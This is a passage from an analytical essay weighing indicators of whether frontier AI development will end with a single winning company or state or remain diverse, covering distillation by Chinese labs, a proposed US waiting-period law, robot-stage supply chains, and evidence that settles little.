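In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. This is one of several ways to follow a leader cheaply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares following in this way to cycling close behind another rider to avoid the wind. Followers also use methods others have proved, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, read blog posts and sometimes steal secrets. People who change employers carry knowledge too, as Lilian Weng presumably did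 when she moved to OpenAI.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead, or a little over three months for each doubling of computing power. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which fits the observed gap of about seven. But IFP had little direct evidence, and ChinaTalk's author thinks unreleased models add another two months to the real gap.

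American developers are now trying to stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If the measures work and IFP is right, the Chinese lag should lengthen over the next year or two, from about seven months towards 13. That would be fairly strong evidence that copying had kept Chinese models close behind American ones.

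If the lag stays near seven months, either the copiers have found a way around the barriers or they never depended on distillation that much. Either explanation would favour sustained diversity. The copiers could plausibly get around the barriers by training on a model's actions, which remain visible to customers who use it for programming. A longer lag could have a cause other than the barriers, such as tighter limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent.

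A developer that keeps its research secret for fear of being copied may be ahead of the others, but companies also keep secrets in markets with many lasting competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

### What governments do

A government could end the rivalry by merging its laboratories into one project or by giving a single developer exclusive access to chips. It could help sustain the rivalry by blocking mergers or guaranteeing smaller developers access to computing power. So far, Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves.

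*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would do more. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a successor takes three months to train, the wait would lengthen each cycle of the feedback loop to five or six months. A three-month lead would then matter less, because the leader could improve its models fewer times before its rivals caught up.

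The same proposal would probably increase the American lead over China, because Amodei wants the rules to come with controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad. But the waiting period would bind only American companies. The net effect would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American chips and models.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such rules let established companies close the market to newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would mainly hinder a company about to reach the frontier. If fewer new companies reached the frontier after such a law passed, that would support Le Pogam's objection.

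An agreement between states is harder to classify. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with China. Such a deal could keep both countries in contention, but if a joint agency became strong enough to enforce it against anyone, the result would also start to resemble Bostrom's singleton.

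### Factories, energy and parts

In the robot stage, the best sign of a future winner would be one country's output doubling every year or so while no other country's did, especially if this lasted longer than the 20-month head start in the growth models.

Power station construction should be one of the earlier signs. Electricity generation would be slow to expand at first, so a country preparing to outgrow the rest would have to start building long before it had enough robots to use the power. The construction would be difficult to hide, but it would be an ambiguous sign, because countries also build power stations for data centres, electric cars and air conditioning.

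Who makes a robot's parts matters as much as who makes the finished machine. Chinese makers ship most humanoid robots, but shipment figures don't show who makes the chips, motors and gears inside. A state gains power over others if it makes a part they need and can't replace quickly, while importing nothing comparable. The equivalent sign for a single company would be owning enough mines, factories and power stations to expand without outside suppliers, and no developer is close to that.

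### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | Winner-take-all path | Sustained diversity | Latest reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | One developer far above the rest | Several rise together | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | One company rates itself |
| Pace of progress | Speeds up at one developer only | Similar at several developers | About twice as fast at Anthropic | Redactions; only well-specified tasks |
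| Unreleased models | Longer delays, with models used for research | Rivals force early release | About four months for Mythos | Safety testing looks the same |
| Computing power in use | One share keeps growing | Shares stay fairly even | Effective number 4.5 out of 5, December 2025 | Wide error ranges; old data |
| Ownership of chips | Owners cut off rival developers | Owners compete to rent chips out | Five companies own 71% | A high share may still be competitive |
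| Acquisitions | Leader buys rivals or their suppliers | New companies replace those bought | Nvidia bought Groq | A failing company may need a buyer |
| Spread of methods | Followers fall back once copying is harder | Followers keep up anyway | China about seven months behind | Unreleased models; chip restrictions |
| Government action | Merges laboratories or favours one | Protects rivals' access | Mostly self-policing | A law can help companies compete and favour one state |
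| Robot stage | One state controls factories, energy and parts | Several states can expand alone | China ships most humanoids | Shipments hide who makes the parts |

### One company or one state

A company is winning if it is pulling ahead of all its rivals, including those in its own country. For a state to be winning, its companies must all be pulling ahead of foreign ones, but they can stay close to one another. A close race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is therefore not evidence against American dominance.

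There are now stronger signs that one state will win than that one company will. The American laboratories are a few months apart and their computing power is fairly evenly spread, whereas China trails by seven months or more with a sixteenth of the computing power. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Few other states seem to be in contention, at least as developers. In robot production, however, the signs favour China.

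If one company wins, its government might take it over, and signs of a winning company would then become signs of a winning state. Observers could distinguish the two by looking at who decides what the best model does and who may use it. If officials start making those decisions, we can no longer infer much about who has power from market shares and revenue.

### Evidence that settles little

AI should get cheaper on both paths, so falling prices are poor evidence for diversity, although they are a popular argument for it. A would-be monopolist might even cut its prices to drive out weaker rivals. If prices had a 95% chance of falling on each path, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and seeing them fall should not change anyone's view of which path is more likely.

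Neither a single benchmark record nor a long list of AI developers does much to tell the two paths apart. Some developer always holds the record, and a single test may favor a skill that developer's latest model happens to have.

Companies' claims that AI self-improvement has begun are also weak evidence, because companies have reasons to make them whether or not they are about to pull ahead. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of it, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" to METR, and OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. If all of these claims are true, they count slightly against a single winner, because several developers would be starting self-improvement at about the same time.

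Share prices reflect too many things at once to tell the two paths apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay to its next model, according to Tech Trenches. Investors may have thought the six-week delay would not hurt the company, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.
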